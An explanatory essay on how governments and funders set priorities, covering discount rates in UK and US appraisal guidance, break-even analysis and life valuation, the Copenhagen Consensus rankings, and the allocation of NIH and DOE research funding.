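The headline rate is now 3%. It follows the *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, which Freeman and Groom (2026) wrote for the Treasury. They cut expected growth to 1.5% and made a few other adjustments, which gave a rate of about 2% for risk-free benefits, close to the yield on inflation-linked government bonds. They then added one percentage point for risk. The Treasury accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

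Freeman and Groom also proposed a much lower rate for "social insurance", meaning projects such as pandemic preparedness whose benefits come mainly when society is in trouble. The table shows what 100 million pounds or dollars due in 100 years is worth today under each set of rates.

| Rates | Value today (millions) |
|---|---|
| Circular A-4, 2003: 7% | 0.1 |
| Circular A-4, 2003: 3% | 5.2 |
| Circular A-4, 2023: 2% | 13.8 |
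| Green Book until October 2026: 3.5%, then 3%, then 2.5% | 5.1 |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal, standard projects: 3%, then 2.5%, then 2.25% | 7.8 |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal, social insurance: 1.5%, then 1%, then 0.75% | 33.9 |

(The 2023 circular would have lowered its rate slightly for distant years, which the table ignores.)

At the 3% and 7% rates in the 2003 US guidance, the present values of a benefit 100 years away differ by a factor of 45. For effects on future generations, the guidance allows an extra calculation at a lower rate, but analysts must still report results at both standard rates. UK appraisals have stopped at 125 years since 2018. Beyond that point, Freeman and Groom would drop standard rates and have analysts model people's welfare directly, because small errors in the rate compound. For a benefit 200 years away, using 2% rather than 2.5% multiplies the present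 value by 2.7.

### Uncertainty and risk aversion

Under the 2003 text of OMB's *Circular A-4*, analysts should report the expected value of costs and benefits along with a range. If a rule has economic effects of $1 billion a year or more, they should also do a formal probability analysis, much like the probabilistic sensitivity analysis that NICE asks for. If scientists disagree too much to support any probability distribution, analysts should describe the results under several plausible scenarios.

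A certain loss of $1 billion has the same expected value as a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion, but many people would pay more to avoid the second. Under the 2003 text, analysts should assume that society is indifferent between them and justify any other assumption. The 2023 revision left more room for risk aversion.

UK appraisals also use expected values. The Treasury has long told planners to correct for their own optimism, including by raising the estimated cost of unusual civil engineering projects by up to 66%. Appraisals account for risk aversion through the discount rate. Freeman and Groom add 1% to the standard rate because most public projects yield more when the economy does well. They think the latest evidence makes it hard to defend economists' older argument that a government can ignore the risk of its projects because it spreads the losses over so many taxpayers. Spreading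 losses doesn't help if projects disappoint at the same time as the whole economy.

Pandemic preparedness does the opposite and helps most when society is poorer, so they subtract 0.5 percentage points from the discount rate. £1 is worth about £1.56 to a society that a disaster has made 30% poorer, based on their estimate of how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. The adjustment is crude, since one rate has to serve for very different disasters. But it works in the right direction, because a standard rate penalises protection against catastrophe for a risk that the protection reduces.

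### Break-even analysis

Sometimes nobody can give a credible probability at all. The official answer is break-even analysis, which asks how likely the harm would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion:

Break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed) = $1 billion ÷ ($1,000 billion × 0.5) = 0.2%

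The rule is worth having if the disaster would otherwise happen more than once in 500 years on average. Officials may be able to agree that it would, even if their estimates run from 1% to 10%. But the calculation assumes the rule's effect is known, and for a rare disaster that effect is often as uncertain as the probability. The break-even point also depends on whose losses count. The 2003 circular focuses on people in the United States, while the 2023 version favoured a global view. The second column of results assumes that a quarter of the loss falls on Americans.

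| Share of the risk removed | Break-even chance a year, all losses | Break-even chance a year, US losses only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1% | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% |

Analyses of US homeland security rules rely heavily on this method. One rule required travellers entering by land from Canada and Mexico to show a passport or similar document. In a 2008 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation used an insurance industry model to estimate the country's expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value they put on casualties. To cover its cost, the rule had to reduce those losses by 7% to 13%, or by 14% to 26% if the true risk was half as large.

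That is a lot to expect from checking documents at one kind of border crossing, but the calculation can't show whether the rule would achieve it. Critics complain that agencies usually publish a break-even figure and stop there. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart went further, calculating that the increase in US domestic security spending after 2001 would be worthwhile only if it dealt with more than 1,600 attacks a year like the failed Times Square bombing of 2010, or over four a day. Defenders of the spending can fairly reply that deterred attacks leave no trace, or that the money is for rarer and much larger attacks. But both replies are claims about how often attacks would happen, which analysts could at least compare with intelligence records and past plots.

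Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, has defended break-even analysis when analysts can set an upper or lower bound on the unknown number. Without such a bound, the method can't show whether the benefits justify the costs.

### Money values for lives

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling rejected pricing lives altogether. Unlike the workers whose wages underlie the VSL, people who breathe a factory's smoke have not accepted danger in return for pay, and Ackerman and Heinzerling think it wrong to treat their deaths as something the factory can buy. They also argue that the method is biased in practice, because costs to industry come with precise figures while benefits that are hard to price in effect count as zero. They would rather set protective standards openly on moral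 grounds, with costs as one consideration.

Sunstein replied that the VSL is a price for small risks, and that regulators who refuse to state a price still set one implicitly. These implicit prices can be erratic, as the huge spread in cost per life saved among Viscusi's safety rules shows. Sunstein also argued that if people would pay at most $100 a year to remove a risk from their drinking water, a rule that adds $500 to their bills makes them worse off by their own judgement.

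This argument is strong when the people protected also pay. In the factory example, the owners may pay instead, and then the protected people's willingness to pay is a poor guide to what they are owed. Sunstein accepts that these cases are harder. But someone still has to decide when the factory has done enough, and Ackerman and Heinzerling don't say clearly where to stop.

In a change that bears on their dispute, EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in a January 2026 rule for power plant turbines, as GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reports. The change covers only those two pollutants, not every rule that prevents deaths. But the journalist Umair Irfan notes that EPA had estimated that its 2024 standard for fine particles would bring $46 billion in health benefits by 2032, against compliance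 costs of about $590 million.

EPA argues that the effects of emissions have become more uncertain as emissions have fallen. It says it will keep quantifying emissions but won't put a monetary value on the harm until it trusts its models enough. EPA head Lee Zeldin said the agency would still consider lives saved. Yet the turbine rule contained no analysis of health benefits, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*. In an email quoted by Newsday, Viscusi called a value of zero for expected lives saved "unprecedented". In November, Farber (2026) was still criticising agencies for overlooking key benefits of the rules they are repealing (*Regulatory Blind Spots*).

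An uncertain benefit is a reason to report a wide range, as Circular A-4 already requires. Leaving the benefit out produces the bias that Ackerman and Heinzerling criticized. But the episode also counts against their remedy, because removing the monetary value placed on these deaths gave them less weight in the analysis.

### Gains to rich and poor

An extra £100 means more to a poor family than to a rich one, but an ordinary benefit-cost ratio counts the two equally. Distributional weights, which the Treasury calls welfare weights, adjust for the difference:

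Weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^*e*

Here *e* measures how quickly extra money loses value as income rises. The Green Book has used 1.3. Freeman and Groom propose 1.25, which gives someone on half the average income a weight of 2.4. OMB's 2023 revision also allowed weights, with *e* set at 1.4. Under the restored 2003 text, agencies describe who gains and who loses but don't weight the totals.

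Suppose a flood barrier costs £120 million, paid by taxpayers on average incomes, and brings £60 million of benefits to a town where people earn half as much. The unweighted benefit-cost ratio is 0.5. Applying a weight of 2.4 to the benefits raises their value to about £143 million and the ratio to 1.2.

Many economists object that the government could give the town £120 million in cash, which is worth twice as much to the town as the barrier. They argue that taxes and benefits are the cheaper way to help the poor. This is right if the cash is on offer, but a transport or environment ministry usually can't offer it, so the town gets the barrier or nothing. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, a paper from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, argues that weights are feasible for many US agencies and counter a bias against people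 on low incomes. The UK's official guidance already provides for weights, but Freeman and Groom find that departments use them inconsistently, and they want weights used routinely in appraisals.

Weighting costs and benefits by income can mislead when the benefit is a lower risk of death. US agencies use one value of a statistical life (VSL) for everybody, although poorer people can afford to pay less for safety. Suppose the average person would pay $100 to remove a small risk, while someone on half the average income might pay only $50. A rule that charges the poorer person $80 then appears to give them a gain of $20 but causes a loss of $30. Multiplying both the $100 and the $80 by a weight of 2.4 makes the error larger, because the single VSL already values the poorer person's safety at more than they would pay. To weight correctly, the analyst has to start from the $50 instead of the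 $100.

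## The Copenhagen Consensus rankings of global problems

Bjørn Lomborg, the Danish author of *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, set up the Copenhagen Consensus to rank projects worldwide by their benefit-cost ratios, even when their objectives differ. The UK Treasury doesn't rank projects with different objectives this way. The first round took place in 2004, when Lomborg ran a Danish government institute for environmental assessment.

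### The 2004 procedure

The question was how best to spend an extra $50 billion over five years to improve the world. The money was notional. Stokey describes how the panel reached its answer:

1. The panel cut a long list of global problems down to ten: climate change, communicable diseases, civil conflict, education, financial instability, corruption, hunger, migration, water and sanitation, and trade barriers.
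2. For each problem, one specialist wrote a paper proposing specific projects, with benefit-cost ratios where possible. Two others wrote comments on it.
3. Eight economists read the ten papers and twenty comments, then spent five days in Copenhagen hearing from the specialists, with one session each morning and one each afternoon.
4. Each economist adjusted the ratios for anything the specialists seemed to have misjudged or left out, and ranked as many proposals as he or she felt able to assess.
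5. The individual rankings went into a single group ranking, which covered 17 of the 30 or so proposals.

(The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *The Copenhagen Consensus* puts the number of economists at nine, but Stokey and the published book list eight.)

The adjustments could be large. Many specialists had valued a year of life at the average income in the country concerned, usually about $1,000. The panel thought this was far too low and used five times income, based on what people in rich countries pay for safety. At a 5% discount rate, a life is then worth $5,000 ÷ 0.05 = $100,000 if the $5,000 a year continues forever, or about $86,000 for forty more years of life. The ratio of 39 for malaria control was based on the lower figure, so if nearly all the benefit came from saving lives, the panel's adjustment could have raised it to almost 200.

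Some of the results were:

| Rank | Proposal | Ratio in the specialist's paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlling HIV/AIDS | 43 |
| 2 | Vitamins and minerals for malnourished people | 36 |
| 3 | Freer trade | 24 |
| 4 | Controlling malaria | 39 |
| 5 | New farming technology for poor countries | 15 |
| 7 | Community water and sanitation | 5 |
| 13 | Basic health services | 2.5–5.8 |
| 15 | A global carbon tax | 2.1 |
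| 16 | The Kyoto Protocol on emissions | 1.8 |
| 17 | A higher carbon tax, in case warming is severe | 3.8 |

The top four proposals would use up the budget, with $27 billion for HIV/AIDS, $12 billion for vitamins and minerals, and $13 billion for malaria. The other, freer trade, needs hardly any public money, but it does require politicians to confront protected industries. Stokey points out that the benefit-cost ratio leaves out this difficulty.

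### The climate proposals

The three climate proposals came last on every panel member's list, although their published benefit-cost ratios were all above 1. The reason was the discount rate. Stokey gives the ratios as 2.1, 1.8 and 3.8 at a rate of 0%, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 at 3%. Most of the panel used 5%, which lowered the ratios further.

The economist William Cline wrote the climate paper, which was published in *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (Lomborg 2004). It confirms the first two ratios. The carbon tax would cost $128 trillion and bring benefits of $271 trillion, both in present values over three centuries, for a ratio of 2.1. The Kyoto Protocol would cost $94 trillion and bring benefits of $166 trillion, for a ratio of 1.77. Only rich countries had to cut emissions under Kyoto, and their benefits came to $55 trillion, or $0.58 for each dollar they spent.

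Cline's 0% is the rate of "pure time preference", the impatience term in the UK Treasury's formula, and not his full discount rate. He also discounted for rising incomes, which adds 1.5% a year if consumption per person grows by 1%. His paper compares different rates of pure time preference, so Stokey's 3% is probably one too, which would make the full discount rate about 4.5%. To justify spending $1 now, a policy has to prevent about $20 of damage 200 years from now at a rate of 1.5%, and about $6,700 at 4.5%.

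Cline thought it wrong to value people's welfare less merely because they live later. Stokey defended 5%, which most of the other papers had used, as reasonable within the range of market interest rates. The usual argument for a market rate is that society could invest the money elsewhere and leave future generations better off than a carbon tax would. Cline replied that nobody could keep such a fund intact for them, since most capital lasts 10 to 15 years and extra schooling today helps today's children, not those living two centuries from now. This is a good argument against relying on a fund to compensate the victims of climate change, but it doesn't show that his 1.5% discount rate is right.

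Cline's third proposal dealt with the possibility that the climate is much more sensitive than scientists expected. The usual estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. One study had put the 90% range at 1.0 to 9.3°C, which left a 5% chance of more than 9.3°C. Cline borrowed an approach from banks, which estimate how much they could lose in all but the worst few per cent of cases, and asked what carbon tax would be worth paying if the figure were 9.3°C. (Stokey describes this proposal as a stricter version of Kyoto, but Cline's paper presents it as a tax.)

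The severe scenario nearly doubled the ratio at Cline's own rate, from 2.1 to 3.8. At the higher rate it made no difference, and the proposal finished last. One reason is that a more sensitive climate takes longer to warm up. In the projection Cline used, greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide by 2075. The resulting warming arrives by 2125 if the sensitivity is 2.9°C, but not until 2285 if it is 9.3°C. At 5%, $1 million of damage in 2285 was worth about $1 in 2004. A panel that discounts at market rates will therefore give very little weight to even a very bad outcome if it unfolds this slowly.

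### A proposal with no track record

The highest benefit-cost ratio, 214, was for a proposal that the panel didn't rank. Middle-income countries often have to borrow in dollars. If a country's currency loses half its value, its dollar debts double in local money, which can set off a financial crisis. The economist Barry Eichengreen proposed that the World Bank and rich governments issue bonds in a basket of these countries' currencies, to create a market in which the countries could borrow too. He estimated that this would cost $0.5 billion a year in extra interest and prevent crises costing $107 billion a year.

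Nobody had tried anything like it, and most panel members felt unable to judge whether it would work. Stokey thought the true ratio could be zero. She asked why private banks had not already created the market if the gains were so large. She also argued that any country could avoid the problem by adopting the dollar and that none had done so, although Ecuador and El Salvador both had by 2001.

These reasons suggest the scheme would probably fail, but the panel could still have ranked it. If the bonds had a 5% chance of working as Eichengreen claimed and otherwise achieved nothing, the expected ratio would be 10.7, about twice that of the community water projects in seventh place. The bonds would break even with only about a 0.5% chance of working. Claxton's argument that a health service should decide by expected benefit, however uncertain, would apply here too. In the panel's defence, any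 probability would have been a guess, and a ratio of 214 from a single paper is more likely than most to be badly wrong. But a funder who follows the list gives nothing to an unranked proposal, just as if it had come last.

Most proposals without figures also went unranked, so civil conflict and education dropped out along with financial instability. The proposal to abolish school fees went unranked, although a calculation based on Uganda had suggested that a year of primary school costs $45 per pupil and raises lifetime earnings by about $900, a ratio of 20. Stokey concluded that donors should run more experiments, designed like drug trials, to find out which programmes work. A small trial issue of bonds might have been easier to rank than Eichengreen's full scheme.

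### Sachs's objections

In *Seeking a global solution*, Sachs (2004), an economist who had chaired a WHO commission on health in poor countries, supported asking experts to compare policies but thought Lomborg's project had done it badly.

Sachs first objected that the budget was too small. Fifty billion dollars over five years was about 0.03% of rich countries' income, and these countries had already promised to work towards aid targets that would add $140 billion a year. He argued that such a small sum favoured cheap, narrow schemes over large ones such as climate policy or better health systems. Lomborg replied that governments often fail to deliver the aid they promise, and that even with more money, the list would show where to spend it first.

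Lomborg's reply works for climate, because the panel thought the costs of all three climate proposals exceeded their benefits, and such a project should be rejected whatever the budget. Michael Grubb, another economist, made a stronger objection. He pointed out that no government proposes to take the cost of climate policy out of its aid budget. Rejecting a carbon tax therefore wouldn't free any money for malaria.

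On health, Sachs has the better case. Anne Mills, who wrote the paper on diseases, had warned that programmes against malaria and HIV/AIDS would need stronger health services to succeed. The panel still ranked the two separately, with malaria fourth and basic health services thirteenth. A funder working down the list could pay for drugs and run out of money before funding the clinics that distribute them.

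Sachs also objected that the panel had no natural scientists or public health specialists. Lomborg answered that this was the point of the project, because economists, rather than climatologists or malaria experts, know how to set priorities between climate and disease. That is fair for comparing finished estimates, but the panel also adjusted them, and judging whether a malaria programme can work without clinics takes some knowledge of malaria.

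A panel from one profession may also agree because its members start from the same assumptions, which makes their agreement much weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgements. Stokey attributes much of the agreement at the top of the list to a shared view of the value of life, and most of the eight members also shared the 5% discount rate that ruled out the climate proposals. Lomborg's project nevertheless treated consensus as a sign that economics had something definite to contribute. The economist John Quiggin noted that Lomborg had chosen the panel, and that those members who had taken a public position on Kyoto tended to oppose it.

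Stokey largely agrees with Sachs about the evidence. He complained that the panel had only one paper and two short comments on each problem, and five days to assess 32 proposals. She accepts that none of the ratios was accurate, but argues that some of the differences were so large that better figures would be unlikely to reverse the order. That is plausible for HIV/AIDS at 43 and infant nutrition at 3, but the published cost of deworming turned out to be wrong by a factor of nearly 100, and an error that large could reverse even this order. The order of the top four means very little, because their ratios ranged only from 24 to 43.

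Finally, Sachs thought some of the rankings contradicted the papers. Both commentators on Cline's paper wanted a gentler start than he did, but they supported early limits on carbon emissions that would tighten over time. The panel nevertheless rated a carbon tax as "bad". Stokey replied that the panel took climate change seriously and was rejecting three very expensive proposals. It had discussed a small tax and more research with some sympathy, but did not rank them. Thomas Schelling, who was also on the panel, later said that putting climate change at the bottom was misleading and that he would have ranked a more modest proposal higher.

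In the model Cline's paper started from, lowering the rate of pure time preference from 3% to zero, with nothing else changed, raises the best carbon tax for 2055 from $33 to $240 a ton. Economists who preferred a higher rate therefore had good reason to reject Cline's tax, but by the same reasoning they should have supported a smaller one. They judged only three proposals, but the published list made it look as if they had judged the whole problem of climate change.

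### The rounds of 2008 to 2012

For the second round, the panel had a notional $75 billion to spend over four years. According to *Expert panel ranking* (2009), the ten problems now included air pollution, terrorism, and women and development. Although five of the eight economists had also been on the first panel, the rankings changed a great deal. Vitamin A and zinc for children came first. HIV prevention fell from first to 19th out of 30, and malaria from fourth to 12th. Increased spending on these diseases may already have used up the best opportunities, or the new specialists may have proposed different programmes.

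This time the climate specialists designed their proposals to fit the budget. In *Global Warming* (2008), Gary Yohe and his co-authors preferred a mixture of research, emissions cuts and protection against infectious disease, because each part made the others more effective. At standard discount rates, the benefits of this mixture were well above its costs. The panel ranked research into low-carbon energy 14th and the two proposals that included emissions cuts 29th and 30th. Yohe accused Lomborg of misrepresenting the paper's findings. They later settled the dispute and agreed that the plan for emissions cuts alone had failed because of its design.

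In 2009 a separate round, the Copenhagen Consensus on Climate, compared only climate policies. Its panel ranked research on marine cloud whitening first and carbon taxes near the bottom. In marine cloud whitening, ships would spray seawater into clouds to make them reflect more sunlight. Nobody had tried this on a large scale, just as nobody had issued Eichengreen's bonds. But research is cheap and a funder can stop if the results are poor, so a panel can support it without believing that the technology will work.

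The third global round, in 2012, again had a notional budget of $75 billion. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus III* describes a panel that included four Nobel laureates and drew on 32 new papers. The panel ranked a package of vitamins and minerals first, malaria treatment second, and research on reflecting sunlight 12th out of 16. Deworming came fourth, a year after GiveWell had found the errors in its published cost, though the case for deworming rested partly on educational benefits. The panel didn't rank freer trade, which had come third in 2004 and second in 2008, because the obstacles to it are political and more money would not remove them.

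The Copenhagen Consensus Center credits the 2004 and 2008 rounds with directing significantly more money to HIV/AIDS and to vitamins and minerals. It gives no figures, and spending on HIV/AIDS would have risen anyway. In January 2003, more than a year before the first ranking, President George W. Bush announced a $15 billion programme against the disease. To show that the rankings affected spending, someone would need to find donors who changed their plans because of them, or compare spending on highly ranked problems with spending on similar problems that ranked lower.

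### Twelve policies in 2023

The 2023 project marked the halfway point to the United Nations' 2030 development goals. Economists looked for large-scale policies that would return at least $15 for every dollar spent in the poorer half of the world. They found twelve, including tuberculosis treatment, bednets, better teaching, childhood vaccines and agricultural research. No panel ranked them. The economists used the same discount rate and value of life throughout, and outside experts reviewed the papers over about two years. This addressed two of the main weaknesses of 2004, the lack of time and the inconsistent figures.

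The search also took account of marginal returns. In 2015 the economists had estimated that expanding mobile phone coverage would return $17 per dollar. By 2023 most countries had much better coverage and further investment would achieve less, so the project dropped mobile coverage.

According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *The 12 best investments for the world*, the policies would cost an average of $41 billion a year until 2030, save 4.2 million lives a year and bring $1.1 trillion a year in economic benefits. Lomborg has also put the total benefits at $2.1 trillion, probably by including the money value of the lives saved. The $1 trillion difference is about $240,000 per life, compared with the project's values of $150,000 in 2025 and $212,000 in 2030, in 2020 prices. The average benefit-cost ratio is 52 using the larger total, and would be about 27 with no money value on the lives.

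More than half of the $1.1 trillion comes from better teaching, which would cost $9.8 billion a year and raise pupils' future earnings by $604 billion in present value. The economic benefits of the other eleven policies are about 16 times their cost. As with the top of Ord's list of health interventions, the true returns are probably lower than the estimates, but the policies would still be well worth funding even if the returns were several times lower.

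The project used a discount rate of 8%, close to the average that governments outside the rich world use. At that rate, a benefit a century from now counts for about 1/2,200 of its value, so a policy that mainly helps people after 2100 has almost no chance of returning 15 times its cost. None of the twelve policies is about climate change or AI risk, and AI risk was not among the problems in any of the three global rounds.

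## Allocating public research money by burden and by portfolio

The Copenhagen Consensus named agricultural research among the best investments in 2023, but most research is hard to rank by benefit-cost ratio because nobody knows beforehand what it will discover. Some people want public funders to divide the money according to how much harm each problem does. Other methods rely on experts to score research questions or estimate each project's chance of success. Much of the evidence on how funders choose comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, with a budget of about $48 billion in 2025.

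### How closely NIH spending follows burden

In the 1990s some members of Congress suspected that NIH favoured certain diseases for political reasons. One of them, Ernest Istook, worried that the diseases costing taxpayers most were not getting a proportionate share of NIH funding, according to Agnew's *Decisions, Decisions*.

Gross, Anderson and Powe tested the complaint in *The relation between funding by the National Institutes of Health and the burden of disease* (1999). They compared NIH's 1996 spending on 29 diseases with several measures of the harm each disease did in the United States in 1994. Spending had no relation to the number of people who had a disease and only a weak one to the number it killed. DALYs, or years of healthy life lost, were the best predictor and explained 39% of the variance in spending.

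Congress asked the Institute of Medicine to review how NIH set its priorities, and in 1998 the Institute recommended that NIH give more attention to disease burden. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison for 2006 in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* to see whether anything had changed. DALYs now explained only 33% of the variation in funding between diseases. A disease with twice the DALYs of another received 37% more money on average. Adding the income of each disease's charities, a rough measure of public interest, raised the share explained to 41%.

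The table shows the diseases furthest from the average pattern in 2006.

| Condition | NIH funding ($m) | DALYs (thousands) | Funding per DALY | Gap from funding predicted by DALYs ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 2,902 | 583 | $4,978 | +2,474 |
| Diabetes | 1,038 | 1,473 | $705 | +390 |
| Conditions around birth | 789 | 793 | $995 | +297 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 67 | 1,647 | $41 | −613 |
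| Injuries | 355 | 4,484 | $79 | −691 |
| Depression | 335 | 4,564 | $73 | −719 |

The last column compares each disease's funding with what the regression predicts from NIH's overall spending pattern, not with a share proportional to its burden. If NIH had divided the same $11.9 billion strictly by DALYs, every disease would have received about $434 per DALY. Depression would then have received nearly $2 billion, which makes its shortfall more than twice as large as the one the regression gives. Cervical cancer received less than the regression predicts but more than its proportional share. The choice of harm measure also matters, since depression caused hardly any recorded deaths and its $335 million looks generous by deaths alone. But Gross and colleagues found that AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia were generously funded on every measure they used to predict funding.

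Burden also changes much faster than budgets. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found that the burden of 46 diseases in 2019 explained 29% of the variance in that year's funding, while their funding in 2008 explained 88%. Adding burden to past funding did not explain significantly more of the variance. Between 2008 and 2019, the share of US DALYs due to drug use disorders rose by 58%, but their funding rose by only 25% after inflation. Funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias more than quadrupled, although their share of DALYs rose by only 4%.

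*The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding* (Carter and Gevorkian, 2024) is the newest comparison across many diseases. It covers 27 conditions, and Carter and Gevorkian left AIDS out of the main results because it distorted them. DALYs explained an average of 13% of the variance in funding across the years studied, and no measure of burden explained more than about 5% in 2019. Carter and Gevorkian attribute a recent decline in the correlation to the money that Congress set aside for Alzheimer's research from 2016. Some scientists responded by adding a mention of Alzheimer's to barely related grants.

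These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. Carter and Gevorkian used each disease's raw share of money and burden, so a few heavily funded diseases dominate the result. Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which compare diseases by ratios. With AIDS included, nearly the same 1996 data give 39% with logarithms and close to zero with raw shares. In all these studies, burden explains well under half of NIH's choices, and none found that the link was getting stronger.

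### Should research money be proportional to burden?

The case for proportional funding can be set out as follows:

1. NIH should use its budget to prevent as much illness and early death as possible.
2. The more harm a disease does, the more a given advance against it is worth.
3. Scientists pursue the best ideas first, so returns diminish and NIH should spread its money across many diseases.
4. Research on one disease is about as promising as research on another, and mainly benefits that disease.
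5. So each disease should get money in proportion to its burden.

Funding diseases in proportion to their burden is best only if returns diminish in a particular way. Suppose one disease causes 4 million DALYs a year and another 1 million, and each doubling of a disease's research budget eventually removes 2% of its burden. If NIH spends $400 million on the first and $100 million on the second, an extra $1 million removes about 290 DALYs a year from either, so the proportional split is best. The larger disease should get more than four times as much if returns diminish more slowly than this, and less than four times as much if they diminish faster. NIH's actual pattern, 37% more money for twice the burden, would be about right if the marginal return fell with the square of the budget. But nobody has measured how fast returns fall for each disease.

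Research on some diseases is also probably more promising than research on others. If each doubling removed 6% of the smaller disease's burden instead of 2%, the best split of the $500 million would be about $286 million and $214 million. NIH has often defended its choices by citing such differences in scientific opportunity. Ballreich and colleagues doubt this defence because the same diseases are unlikely to have stayed the most promising for 11 years, or for the 23 years covered by a second comparison.

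Their argument is persuasive, though past funding can create opportunity by training scientists and equipping laboratories. The economist Lichtenberg found that NIH's older institutes tend to have much larger budgets than its younger ones. That could be because of inertia, because established fields have advantages, or because Congress created institutes for the most important diseases first.

Spillovers weaken the case further. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, traced patents back to the NIH research behind them and found that half were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. AIDS research, for instance, contributed to drugs for hepatitis C. Suppose half the benefit of research on either disease in the earlier example is spread evenly over both. An advance in the larger field is then worth 1.9 times as much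 as one in the smaller, rather than four times, so burden still matters, but less than the proportional rule assumes.

Finally, it makes sense for a public funder such as NIH to spend more where companies spend less. NIH paid for 28% of US medical research in 2008, while drug, biotechnology and device companies paid for 59%. According to *Financing of U.S. Biomedical Research and New Drug Approvals across Therapeutic Areas* (2009), industry was the main funder in most of the areas studied, but NIH was the main funder for AIDS, other infections and cancer.

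Other funders don't fill every gap, though. *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, a 2025 comparison of scientific publications worldwide from 1999 to 2021, found that cancer and neurological disorders accounted for a larger share of research than of DALYs. Heart disease, respiratory infections, and maternal and newborn disorders received less research than their share of DALYs.

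Burden alone is therefore a poor formula for dividing a research budget, much as Williams argued it is for health care. It is more useful for finding allocations that need an explanation. In 2006, NIH spent about 120 times as much per DALY on AIDS as on COPD. Some of that gap may be justified, but NIH should be able to explain it.

### Scoring research questions

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed a way to compare individual research questions, with burden as only one of several criteria. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* explains that 15 experts designed it between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank support. More than 200 published studies have since used it. An exercise has four stages:

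1. Funders and policymakers choose the problem, the population, the time frame and the criteria.
2. Specialists propose research questions, then each scores them separately.
3. Other people with a stake in the results, such as patients or health workers, decide how much weight each criterion gets.
4. The organisers calculate the scores and check how far the specialists agree.

Specialists answer simple questions, such as whether a study could reach its goal or would get ethical approval. As *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Almost One Million Deaths from Birth Asphyxia* describes, "yes" counts as 1, "no" as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5, and specialists leave a question blank if they don't know enough. If 12 say yes, 4 are undecided, 2 say no and 2 leave it blank, the score is 14 ÷ 18 = 0.78. The overall score is a weighted average across the criteria. *Improving equity in respiratory disease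 outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* describes it as the scorers' "collective optimism" about an idea.

Here is an invented comparison of two proposals on childhood pneumonia:

| Criterion | New vaccine | Study of why parents delay seeking care |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Feasible | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Deliverable | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Reduces burden | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Fair to the poor | 0.60 | 0.85 |
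| Average, equal weights | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Average, burden counted three times | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With equal weights, the study of parents scores highest by a clear margin. If burden counts three times as much as each of the other criteria, the vaccine scores slightly higher (0.764 against 0.757).

The time frame can matter as much as the weights. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* (2011) reports an exercise in which specialists had to consider deaths in the next few years. The questions they ranked highest were mostly about getting existing care to more children, such as what stops families from seeking treatment. New vaccines and drugs were unlikely to rank high, since few could go from laboratory to clinic by 2015. A funder planning for 2040 should not simply reuse that list.

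A deeper flaw is that the method averages chances that should be multiplied, because research helps only if scientists can answer the question and health services can use the result. A project that every specialist considers unanswerable but otherwise perfect would score 0.80, the same as the study of parents, yet its expected benefit is zero. CHNRI's usual criteria also leave out the cost of the research. The method is a transparent way to collect opinions and draw up a shortlist, but a funder still needs some estimate of cost and benefit to choose from that list.

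### Decision trees for energy research

Evaluations of US energy research treat chance more explicitly. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to evaluate research at the Department of Energy (DOE). In 2005 the Council published a method for estimating the future benefits of DOE programmes, and its *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) tested the method on six of them.

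For each programme, a panel of experts draws a decision tree with two main branches, one with government support and one without. Along each branch, the panel estimates the chances of various levels of technical success, and then the chance that people will adopt the technology, given the competing products and whatever else they need to use it. The programme's value is the difference in expected benefit between the branches.

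The National Academies' *Guidance on Prospective Benefits Evaluation* illustrates this with invented figures for a programme to develop more efficient lighting. Its figure for total benefits also accounts for progress in other countries.

| Best lighting that US industry achieves | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 150 lumens per watt | 10% | 0% |
| 100 lumens per watt | 50% | 30% |
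| No advance | 40% | 70% |
| Expected benefit to the US | $3,136m | $2,323m |

The programme is worth $813 million. Crediting it with the whole $3,136 million would overstate its value almost fourfold, because companies and foreign laboratories would have made much of the progress anyway.

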